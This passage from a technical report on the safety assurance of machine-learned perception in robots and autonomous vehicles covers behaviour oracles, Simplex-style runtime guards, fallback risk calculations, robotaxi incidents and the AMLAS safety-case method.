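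Monitoring continues to produce evidence after deployment. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that sets out how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct its cause. If the robot raises repeated alarms in a corner of the site where crews have begun cutting stone, the engineers can inspect the images, test the detector on them and revise the safety case. They can learn little about stone dust from an absence of alarms until somebody checks whether the monitor reacts to it.

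## Can a second model predict when the first will fail?

An out-of-distribution detector may raise the same alarm for a thin haze that barely affects the construction-site robot's obstacle detector and for a dust cloud that stops it from working. The robot could respond more sensibly if it had an estimate of how much worse the obstacle detector was likely to perform. A behaviour oracle is a second model that developers train to make this estimate from the current camera image. *Know What You Know* (Langford and Cheng, 2021) introduced Enlil, a method for building behaviour oracles for known unknowns that developers can simulate.

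### Learning from another network's failures

As with Enki, Langford's retraining tool, the developers describe a condition as a list of settings, called a context, and supply a function that adds the condition to real photographs. Rainfall, for example, has an angle between 45 and 135 degrees, a density and an intensity that each range from 0 to 100%, and a seed that fixes the random details. The developers also decide which levels of performance to tell apart.

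For his object detectors, Langford used three categories based on recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds. Enlil applies a context to a set of photographs, runs the detector with and without it, and assigns one of these labels:

- **Object misdetection:** recall for all objects falls by more than 5%.
- **Pedestrian misdetection:** overall recall holds up, but recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%.
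- **Successful detection:** neither of these happens.

Randomly chosen contexts make poor training data because some categories hardly appear. When Langford added random lens flares to street photographs from Waymo's public collection, he got about 50 flares in the "successful detection" category and 8 in "pedestrian misdetection" for every one in "object misdetection". A network trained on those examples could score well by nearly always predicting success.

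Enlil therefore runs a separate evolutionary search for each category. While Enki looks for contexts that affect a network in different ways, Enlil looks for contexts that differ in appearance but put the detector in the same category, and it discards candidates that fall into another. It tried about 1,400 flares to collect 400 for each category. Langford estimates that random sampling would have needed about 24,000. The search added about an hour of computing on one workstation.

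The oracle then learns from the altered photographs, in two steps:

image → estimated settings → predicted category

Enlil first trains the second step on the settings and categories that the search recorded, then freezes it and trains the rest of the network to estimate the settings from the image. Given a photograph with a raindrop on the lens, the oracle estimates the drop's position, radius and blur, and predicts the category from those four numbers.

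Engineers can check the estimated settings against the image to help them understand why the oracle gave a warning. But the oracle chooses the category from those settings alone, and they contain no information about who is standing behind the raindrop. It can therefore predict how such a raindrop affects the detector on average, but not whether the detector will miss this particular worker.

"Successful detection" is also defined relative to the detector's performance on unaltered images. The KITTI detector found only 70% of pedestrians and cyclists in those images, so a light drizzle that leaves the figure at 70% counts as successful. An oracle that always predicted the right category would therefore give no warning in that drizzle, even though the detector missed 30% of them.

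### Accuracy by condition

Langford tested oracles on KITTI and on the Waymo photographs, where the detector found 95% of all objects and 91% of pedestrians and cyclists in unaltered images. He simulated fog, lens flare, single raindrops on the lens and falling rain. The table shows how often oracles trained on 1,200 contexts were right, by true category. The last column gives the average for oracles trained on random contexts instead.

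| Photographs and condition | Object misdetection | Pedestrian misdetection | Successful detection | Average | Average, random contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 98.5% | 90.1% | 76.4% | 88.3% | 63.4% |
| KITTI, lens flare | 85.0% | 75.3% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| KITTI, raindrop | 89.3% | 79.2% | 88.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% |
| KITTI, rainfall | 89.7% | 73.3% | 27.3% | 63.4% | 57.6% |
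| Waymo, fog | 97.8% | 81.1% | 76.4% | 85.1% | 79.8% |
| Waymo, lens flare | 80.4% | 40.3% | 80.3% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| Waymo, raindrop | 77.0% | 52.8% | 88.4% | 72.8% | 63.3% |
| Waymo, rainfall | 82.1% | 60.7% | 36.0% | 59.6% | 49.4% |

Enlil's balanced examples clearly help. An oracle that gave the same answer every time would average 33.3%, and one of the randomly trained oracles almost always gave the same answer. After training on 300 random raindrops on the Waymo photographs, it correctly classified 99.9% of the harmless drops and none of the harmful ones.

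Fog was the easiest condition to judge and rainfall the hardest. On KITTI, the rainfall oracle correctly labelled only 27.3% of harmless rain. The other 72.7% led to false alarms, because both of the other categories are warnings. The Waymo flare oracle's errors were more worrying, since it correctly labelled only 40.3% of the flares that mainly affected pedestrians. Langford's results do not show how many of the rest it labelled harmless and how many it put in the other warning category.

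The averages give each category equal weight, but the categories aren't equally common. Of 15 random flares on the KITTI photographs, about 13 are harmless. The oracle would raise false alarms for about 2 of those 13 and correct alarms for at most the other 2, so at least about half of its alarms would be false. This count leaves out images with no flare, which are the great majority on most drives.

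As in the Enki experiments, the same functions simulated the weather for training and testing. Langford also tried an oracle on two real photographs with raindrops on the lens, and it recognised the raindrops and predicted trouble in both. This is encouraging, but two photographs are too few to estimate accuracy. Because both contained a disruptive drop, the test also couldn't show whether the oracle raises false alarms.

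### Requirements that the rover checks as it drives

A prediction prevents harm only if the rover acts on it. In MoDALAS, the 2021 system that the Michigan State claim comes from, Langford and colleagues connected the oracle to a model of the rover's requirements. They wrote the model in KAOS, a notation for breaking a broad goal, such as navigating the site, into smaller ones until each is the job of a single component. A KAOS model also includes events that threaten a goal and further goals for dealing with those events. It sets out what the system has to do, whereas a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation is an argument that the system is safe.

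Each goal has a utility function, which turns measurements into a number from 0 (not met) to 1 (fully met). A goal's utility is the lowest of its subgoals' utilities if all of them must be met, and the highest if meeting any one is enough.

Strict goals can fail over trivial differences. The rover needs a friction reading of 2 newtons and a tyre pressure of 221 kilopascals (about 32 psi) before it can rely on its brakes. In one of Langford's examples, the readings are 1.9 newtons and 31.9 psi. Under strict goals, both score 0, so the rover might call for a human supervisor because of sensor noise.

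RELAX, a language for writing requirements, lets developers say that a value should be "as close as possible" to a target. Langford let the friction score fall steadily from 1 at 2 newtons to 0 at 1.5, and the pressure score from 1 at the target to 0 at about 2 psi on either side:

friction: (1.9 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 0.8

pressure: 1 − (32 − 31.9) / 2 = 0.95

The braking goal requires both, so it scores 0.8, which is above the chosen threshold of 0.5, and the rover continues. Developers have to decide which goals can be relaxed in this way, and a requirement that must always hold should stay strict.

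The functions need checking too. The friction function, as Langford printed it, returns 1 for any reading of 0.5 newtons or more, so it would accept much more slippery ground than he intended. His published score of about 0.8 shows that the software he ran worked differently, but the same error in working code would disable the check.

### One dust cloud

The rover's oracle covers rainfall, dust and lens flare. Its categories are based only on the drop in overall recall. Distances below are in metres and speeds in metres per second.

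| Category | Drop in recall | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 0, little impact | Less than 5% | Keep the ordinary limits |
| 1, degraded | 5% to 10% | Stay at least 1.0 from objects, at a speed of at most 0.2 |
| 2, compromised | 10% or more | Stop |

The software runs in a loop of four stages: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. In Langford's main example, the rover is approaching a construction worker when a dump truck drives off and raises a cloud of dust.

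1. **Monitor.** The camera sends each image to the object detector and to the oracle. The oracle estimates the settings of the dust cloud and changes its prediction from category 0 to category 1. The monitoring software records the change.
2. **Analyse.** The change triggers a check of the KAOS model, which includes the rule "if the category is 1, then distance ≥ 1.0 and speed ≤ 0.2". The rover is still driving under its ordinary limits, so the rule fails. The software searches a list of prepared responses for one that applies to category 1, and finds "Reconfigure to Cautious Mode".
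3. **Plan.** The software translates that response into two settings of the path planner, the minimum distance from obstacles and the maximum speed.
4. **Execute.** The software changes the settings once it is safe to do so. It would not stop the rover in the middle of a fast turn, for example.

The loosest ordinary limits allow a speed of 0.4 and a distance of 0.5, which the rover would cover in 1.25 seconds. In cautious mode, it would take 5 seconds to cover the required distance. When the dust settles, the oracle's prediction returns to category 0 and the software restores the old limits. In another scenario, sunlight reflected from a windscreen causes a lens flare. The oracle predicts category 2, and the rover stops until the flare is gone.

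The demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but it is much weaker evidence that the rover is safer, because Langford gives no accuracy figure for the rover's oracle and does not compare collisions with and without it. Keeping a greater distance also works only for objects that the rover has located. The rover builds a three-dimensional map from lidar and a pair of cameras, so the map may show an object that the object detector misses. If the dust also hides the worker from those sensors, only the lower speed helps him.

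### The same problem one level up

The oracle is also a learned component, trained on simulations of conditions its developers had thought of, so the Michigan State claim applies to it as much as to the detector. Suppose a torn plastic sheet blows across the rover's camera. The oracle can represent the sheet only as some amount of rain, dust or flare. It might estimate thick dust and stop the rover, which would be the right response even though the estimate was wrong. It might instead estimate no dust and predict category 0, and the rover would continue at its ordinary speed.

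Adding a third network to watch the oracle would not solve the problem, because that network would need checking too. At some level, the evidence has to come from outside the training data, for example from tests in real dust or from a simple speed limiter.

Langford claims only that the oracles handle known unknowns, yet he writes in his dissertation that safety-critical learned systems must account for "all possible operating scenarios". In a 2023 journal article, Langford, Chan and colleagues ask for "potentially a broad range" of scenarios, which is closer to what a list of simulated conditions can support.

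An imperfect oracle can still reduce harm. What matters is how often it gives no warning when the detector misses someone:

P(miss without warning) = P(miss) × P(no warning | miss)

Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with people in dust, the detector misses 100 and the oracle gives no warning in 100. If the two kinds of failure are independent, about 10 people go undetected without a warning. If both networks fail on the same images, the number is 100. They may fail together because they receive the same camera image, learned from the same collection of photographs and, in the KITTI and Waymo experiments, used the same kind of image-processing network, a ResNet. But the number could also be well below 10, because thick dust causes more misses and is easier to recognise, so the oracle might be most reliable when the detector misses the most people.

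Langford's accuracy figures measure how often an oracle put a condition in the right category, so they don't settle this question. A safety case would need the last factor in the formula, measured on the images where the detector missed a person.

### Is a failure easier to predict than to avoid?

The best reply to the regress is that the oracle's task may be easier than the detector's. To find a worker in a dust cloud, the detector has to pick out his outline, while the oracle only has to recognise the dust. Langford's fog results support this, since the oracles recognised about 98% of the fog that caused general misdetection.

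Other failures have no visible cause. If the detector misses a crouching worker in clear air, a model that predicts this failure has to notice the worker, which is the task that the detector failed at. For a yes-or-no question the two tasks turn out to be equally hard. Let N(x) be the network's answer to "is there a person here?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let E(x) be 1 when the oracle predicts that this answer is wrong. Engineers could then build a new detector that reverses the answer whenever the oracle predicts a failure:

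N′(x) = N(x) if E(x) = 0

N′(x) = 1 − N(x) if E(x) = 1

The new detector is wrong exactly when the oracle is wrong, so an oracle that misjudged only one image in 1,000 would give the engineers a detector with the same error rate. Nobody can build such an oracle unless it is possible to build a detector that accurate.

The oracle can still be useful if we accept false alarms. Suppose the detector is wrong on 10 images in 1,000 and the oracle warns about 150, including all 10. Reversing the detector's answer on those 150 images would correct 10 errors and introduce 140. If the rover instead slows down at each warning, it does so for 15% of its images, and the oracle has caught every error. Predicting failure is easier than perceiving correctly when failures have visible causes and the system can tolerate a lot of unnecessary caution.

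The most direct way to test whether a particular oracle meets those conditions would be to place people at known positions on real dusty sites, run both networks, and count the detector's misses that came without a warning. The test becomes harder as the detector improves, because misses become rarer. If the detector misses 1 person in 100, collecting the 299 independent misses needed to support a 99% warning rate takes about 30,000 encounters.

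Another experiment would train an oracle on fog, raindrops and rainfall, then test it on lens flare. Good results would be some evidence that the oracle recognises kinds of trouble its developers did not simulate, though a test on one condition would be weak evidence about all the others. A fair test would also compare the oracle with a simple rule, such as slowing the rover whenever the image has low contrast, set to give the same number of warnings. If the rule caught as many of the detector's misses, engineers could use it instead and have much less to verify. Engineers would need to repeat the tests after retraining the detector, because the oracle learned the weaknesses of the old one.

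### From a forecast to a better outcome

Avionics International (2020) describes an approach that predates Enlil. In CAML, a US military research programme, a learning system would record the scenarios in its training data and how well it performed in each. It could then detect when it had entered a scenario where it tended to fail. CAML builds this ability into the learning system itself, while Enlil's oracle is a separate network that developers can replace without changing the detector.

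Langford took the separation further in a framework called Anunnaki, which runs several oracles as independent services alongside the rover's main software. Each oracle receives the same sensor data. When conditions change, another service can replace the ordinary detector with one trained for rain or poor light. This could keep the rover working where MoDALAS would slow or stop it. It also adds a risk, because a mistaken prediction could switch the rover to a detector trained for the wrong conditions.

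Later work, such as the clearance monitor that Lin and colleagues tested in 2025, has moved towards predicting trouble for the whole system. A University of Florida project, described in NSF's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, runs from June 2025 to May 2030. It aims to identify the assumptions a learned system depends on, check them before and during operation, and help the system recover when one fails. The researchers plan to test their methods on small racing cars, underwater vehicles and a model of street traffic.

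Even an accurate forecast does not show that acting on it will help. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* makes this point about systems that monitor human operators for signs of overload, and it applies equally to the rover. The article calls for experiments that compare an adaptive system with a non-adaptive one, with deliberate restraint, and with other plausible policies. The experiments should also test the rules for ending an intervention and whether the monitor can detect a decline in its own reliability. For the rover, that would mean comparing one that switches to cautious mode in dust with one that changes nothing and one that always drives slowly. The result isn't obvious in advance, because slowing down behind a reversing truck may keep the rover in its path for longer.

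## What can a fallback guarantee?

The rover's cautious mode tightens the limits on its driving software but leaves that software in control. The Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, adds a second controller that is simple enough to verify and takes over before the learned one can cause harm. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering those systems.

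### When the switch has to act

In a Simplex system, the main controller performs well but nobody has verified it. The backup controller does much less, perhaps only braking, but engineers can prove how it will behave. A monitor switches control between them.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent the accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which it can still stop. For a vehicle with speed v, at distance d from a fixed obstacle, with brakes that slow it at rate a, the safe set is

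v² / (2a) ≤ d

The left-hand side is the stopping distance. Once the brakes are on, every metre the vehicle travels reduces both sides by one metre, so the inequality remains true until the vehicle stops.

The construction-site robot needs 25 centimetres to stop from its top speed of 1 metre per second. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel 10 centimetres between checks. The monitor therefore has to brake whenever a fixed obstacle is less than 35 centimetres away.

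This proof does not depend on the main controller, so the robot would still stop in time even if the controller's network were badly trained or made errors because of dust. The Michigan State claim does not hold for such a system, because the fallback limits the harm the network can cause, even when the network's response is uncertain. Engineers also don't have to repeat the proof when they retrain the network.

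The proof depends on the distance measurement and the brakes. If mud reduces the braking to 0.5 metres per second every second, the robot needs a metre to stop, so it hits the obstacle at more than 0.8 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can assume the brakes are always muddy, but then the robot has to stop a metre away from everything.

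A cautious backup therefore restricts the main controller. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this restriction for mobile robots. They prepare several backup controllers, and while the robot is driving, the system calculates the region from which each can safely recover under current conditions. It can then choose the backup that leaves the main controller the most freedom. In their experiments, the system stayed safe when they injected faults.

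### Recovering an F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

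The main controller here was a person, but the same guard could work with a neural network flying the aircraft. Software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, it starts the recovery. The system needs the aircraft's position and motion, which the navigation instruments provide, but it doesn't need to recognise anything in a camera image. The guard would respond in the same way to a pilot fainting and a network failing on an unknown unknown, because it responds to the aircraft's path towards the ground, whatever the cause.

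The designers ranked preventing collisions only third among the requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would have reacted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground.

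Other requirements limit what Auto-GCAS can guarantee. It must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can also turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues put its reliability at 98%. If that means it works in 98 of 100 emergencies, it would prevent most such crashes but fall far short of the one-in-a-billion standard for commercial aircraft. Still, by November 2023 it had saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, 2023, *Responsible (use of) AI*).

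### Guards that have to perceive

Auto-GCAS can use a stored map because the ground does not move, but no stored map can show where pedestrians are. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish "assuredly guarded" systems, whose guards use no machine learning, from "unassuredly guarded" ones, whose guards need it, usually for perception. A drone that must stay within a fixed block of airspace is assuredly guarded because ordinary navigation equipment can detect when the drone is about to leave. Designers can sometimes move a system into the assured group by changing its task, for example by giving an automated shuttle bus its own track.

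Automatic emergency braking comes closest to an assured guard for ordinary roads. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that engineers can strongly assure a simple version, with radar and conventional control software, within a very narrow operational design domain, or micro-ODD, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

Such a guard leaves many hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American Automobile Association test in which existing braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. An emergency stop can also cause a rear-end collision, and the guard may brake hard even when the main system has correctly identified an object as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it.

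Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a guard with wider coverage. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program groups lidar points into obstacles without classifying them. The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. This gives the car a maximum safe speed. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.02 and b is 0.3 metres. The program is then certain to detect an obstacle 1 metre tall from 35 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second can stop within that distance from about 64 km/h. For an obstacle half a metre tall, the range falls to 10 metres and the safe speed to about 30 km/h. For a person lying flat, no more than 30 centimetres high, there is no useful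 guarantee at any speed.

The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues note that the assumption about obstacles fits roads where a barrier separates oncoming traffic, but they describe crossing traffic as an open problem. The guarantee would not have covered the pedestrian in Tempe, who was walking across the road. Thick dust could also violate the assumption about sensors if it scattered the laser light.

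Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop whenever its guard detects a critical obstacle that the learned system missed, even one in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces unnecessary stops by letting the guard use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee when only the learned obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails too, neither design offers a guarantee, and Synergistic Simplex can be riskier than Perception Simplex.

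They argue that lane detection is independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. But both use the same sensor data, and in their main experiment one network provided both, so glare or dust could disrupt both at once. The team ran that experiment in a simulator, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic, so it provides little evidence of how often this would happen.

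Engineers could cover more hazards with a set of guards, each for its own micro-ODD. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a short-range guard for city traffic and a longer-range guard for motorways, with a selector to activate the right one. Each guard becomes easier to assure, but safety also depends on the selector. The selector will probably need machine learning, although Bloomfield and Rushby expect its task to be simple enough to assure. That seems reasonable for telling a motorway from a city street, but a condition missing from training may not fit any micro-ODD.

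### Two sensors and one hard scene

If no single perception system is good enough, engineers can use two different ones, such as a camera with one network and lidar with another. If each misses 1 person in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss 1 person in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic because some scenes are hard for every system.

Let q₁(x) be the probability that the camera system misses a person in scene x, and q₂(x) the probability that the lidar system does. Even if the two fail independently within each scene, the overall rate is

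P(both miss) = average of q₁(x)q₂(x) = (average q₁)(average q₂) + covariance(q₁, q₂)

The covariance is positive when the same scenes tend to be hard for both systems. Suppose each system misses 10% of people in one scene in 1,000 and nobody in other scenes, so it misses 1 person in 10,000 on average. If the hard scenes are the same for both, they miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times more often than multiplying their average miss rates would predict. If no scene is hard for both, they never miss the same person.

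Two sensors can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided each works well where the other is weak. Engineers can rely on this only if they know which scenes are hard for each sensor, and they usually don't know this for conditions missing from training. Bloomfield and Rushby say testing can justify modest confidence in independence, but not enough for very high reliability.

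They still recommend diversity, but claim less for it. Nuclear plants have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have strongly assured. The limitation system doesn't have to guarantee safety, because its job is to make emergency shutdowns rare. In a car, a second learned system could change lanes early to avoid the cardboard box "just in case", so the emergency brake would be needed less often.

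### Guard the component, or assure it?

Bloomfield and Rushby's preference for guards is part of a wider dispute about learned components, which they describe in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) as a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". From their dependability perspective, engineers should treat learned components as "untrusted black boxes" and check them from outside. Strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, which nobody has for a large neural network, and tests cover only a small fraction of the situations it may meet. They think it is intrinsically difficult to make the component itself trustworthy, and that trying to do so usually provides little credible assurance.

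Hodge and colleagues set out a process close to the opposing trustworthiness perspective, with measurable requirements for the learned component, independent testing and continued monitoring. This approach treats the component as something engineers can specify, test and correct, even if they can't explain each of its weights.

The strongest example of verifying learned components directly comes from Katz and colleagues, who proved properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can verify small networks with few inputs, but not that they can verify the much larger ones that interpret camera images.

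The case for assuring the component is stronger on ordinary roads than they allow in their strongest statements. A guard that reliably recognises a crossing pedestrian will probably include a learned component, which someone must then assure. They acknowledge this in their longer report and say that both perspectives are needed.

The quality of the main controller also affects how often the guard has to act. If the main controller creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the guard fails in 1 of 10,000 such situations, an accident happens about once in 10 million hours. If the main controller creates one every hour, the same guard allows an accident about every 10,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Zheng and colleagues favor supporting the learned controller with testing and verification and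 using a Simplex layer to cover the remaining gap.

### A sum with four inputs

Many proposed systems use a novelty detector to trigger the fallback, instead of a direct check on distance. The rate of harm then depends on four numbers:

harm rate = u × [c × f + (1 − c) × m]

Here u is how often the system meets an untrained condition, c is the share of those encounters that the detector catches, f is the probability that the fallback is unsafe when it activates, and m is the probability that a missed encounter causes harm. Suppose a vehicle has 0.001 untrained encounters an hour and detects 95% of them, its fallback is unsafe in 1% of activations, and half of all missed encounters cause harm. Then

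0.001 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.0000345

That is about one harmful event every 29,000 hours, compared with one every 2,000 hours without the fallback. The table shows how the result changes with each input.

| Change to the example | Harmful events per million hours |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5 |
| The fallback is never unsafe | 25 |
| The detector catches 99% | 14.9 |
| The detector catches everything | 10 |
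| The detector catches only half | 255 |
| The fallback is unsafe in 10% of activations | 120 |
| Untrained encounters are ten times as common | 345 |

None of the four inputs is easy to assure. Developers can estimate u from a log of unusual events, but the log omits events that nobody recognised as unusual. The 95% might come from a benchmark whose makers chose the unfamiliar inputs. The value of m is largely a guess, since nobody has a representative sample of accidents in conditions not yet encountered.

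The 1% value for f has to hold in untrained conditions, where mud or floodwater can affect the brakes as well as confuse the camera. This figure looks the most secure because developers can activate a fallback thousands of times on a test track, but those tests may not cover such conditions. If developers can justify only the value of u, f could be as high as 100%, so the upper limit is 1,000 harmful events per million hours.

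The sum also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the detector raises one every ten hours, and the fallback is unsafe in 1 of 10,000 activations in ordinary conditions. False alarms would then add 10 harmful events per million hours. If the fallback were unsafe in 1% of false alarms too, they would add 1,000, about 29 times the original total.

### A pull-over and a power cut

In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

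Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback because it gets a car out of the traffic, but if a person is under the car, the safe action is to stay still. A proof that the car would reach the kerb without hitting anything around it would not have covered this case unless it included the space underneath. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have contained a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They would expect training to cover other objects there, such as traffic cones, so the system would have to generalise from a cone to a person. They also use the case to show why different perception systems may all fail together.

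On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of junctions. Waymo's software already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and Cyprus Mail reports that its cars passed through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late.

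In a hypothetical fleet, ten remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 100 arrive every minute, 800 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait 40 minutes. A fallback that works for one car can therefore fail when a whole fleet needs it. Waymo had set up its confirmation process early in its deployment, presumably when it had far fewer cars.

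The stopped cars put other people at risk. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) quotes a 5:46 p.m. text message in which San Francisco's mayor told Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day. People had to remove about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

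Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. That may explain the gridlock as a whole, but it does not explain the blocked fire engine. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked one another, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

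Waymo planned a software update to help its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). The update should reduce the number of requests for a human check, so its effect on safety depends on how often the removed checks had prevented a mistake.

### When is stopping safe?

In the braking calculation, a stationary vehicle is always safe because neither it nor the obstacle moves. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar reason for making stopping the backup for ground vehicles, but specify that the vehicle should stop in a safe location. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so their backup might be to fly in a circle.

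Stopping on a road can be unsafe. Water can rise around the car, traffic can approach from behind, or a fire engine may need to get past. The risk lasts until the car moves again. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, estimates that each robotaxi blockage takes about 20 minutes to resolve (cited in GSMinfo). But Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymos idling in holiday gridlock ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours.

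The car often has to either stop at once or find a better place to stop. Stopping at once requires little perception but can leave the car in a dangerous place. Pulling over usually leaves it somewhere safer, but requires steering past people and vehicles in the same conditions in which its perception was judged unreliable. The fallback is simpler for the construction-site robot because it is slow and can stop safely in most places, though not, for example, behind a reversing truck.

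An operator can avoid some of these decisions by taking vehicles off the road early. Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet before heavy rain on 18 November 2026 and paused the service at around 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another became disabled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

The driving rules could also require a safe stopping place. Hobbs and colleagues require every action a guard takes to leave another safe action available, a property they call viability. For a car, this could mean entering a junction only when it can get out on the far side without further help. In the power cut, such a rule would have kept waiting cars out of the middle of junctions, but they would still have blocked the lanes behind them.

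## How is a safety case written when the training data are known to be incomplete?

The developers of the construction-site robot could by now have results from tests in dust, a proof about the brakes, a runtime monitor and a fallback. None of these covers every condition the robot might meet. A safety case has to combine them into one argument, and it should also record what they leave uncovered.

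### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. The method, developed at the University of York, is mainly for components that learn from labelled data and then stay fixed. At the end of each stage of the method, developers fill in a template of claims and evidence.

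| Stage | Claim about coverage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's safety requirements apply in a stated environment | Descriptions of the system and its environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements name the ways in which inputs can vary, such as lighting | Expert reviews, or simulations of a system that meets the requirements |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to make a safe model possible | A log of how developers collected the data, checks for gaps, and a reason for accepting each gap |
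| 4. Learning | The model meets the requirements on data held back from training | Internal test results and a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on data its developers have never seen | Independent tests, formal proofs, or both |
| 6. Deployment | The system stays safe when the model makes an error or an assumption fails | Tests of the whole system, a log of expected errors, and monitoring in use |

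The first two stages turn a requirement on the system into requirements that developers can measure. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians there. This becomes a requirement that the network detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and across a defined range of lighting. The argument assumes that the original requirement was correct, and the evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole car.

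Stage 3 does not require complete data. Hawkins and colleagues describe a classifier for road signs, where there are 16,856 combinations of 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion. Developers who check these systematically might find that they have no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light early-morning rain. They then have to explain why the gap doesn't make the system unsafe. Some gaps are unavoidable, since nobody can collect images of young children crossing in front of fast cars.

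The safety case therefore depends heavily on the explanations, and Hawkins and colleagues give no rule for when one is good enough. The check also finds gaps only in the factors that somebody listed. If nobody listed dust, a dataset could contain all 16,856 combinations and still have no examples of it.

In stage 5, a separate team tries to make the model fail. The team hides its test data from the developers, who might otherwise fix the model's errors on those images without fixing the general weakness. In stage 6, the developers list their assumptions and arrange to check them while the system is in use. If a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, for example, the car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk. The developers also log the errors they expect from the model and show that the system tolerates them. The log can't include errors nobody expected,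 so this part of the argument works best for known unknowns.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a commercial driving simulator. The safety case, code and data are public. When radar detects an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If it does, and the detection also passes some common-sense checks, such as that a pedestrian can't be in mid-air, the car brakes as hard as it can.

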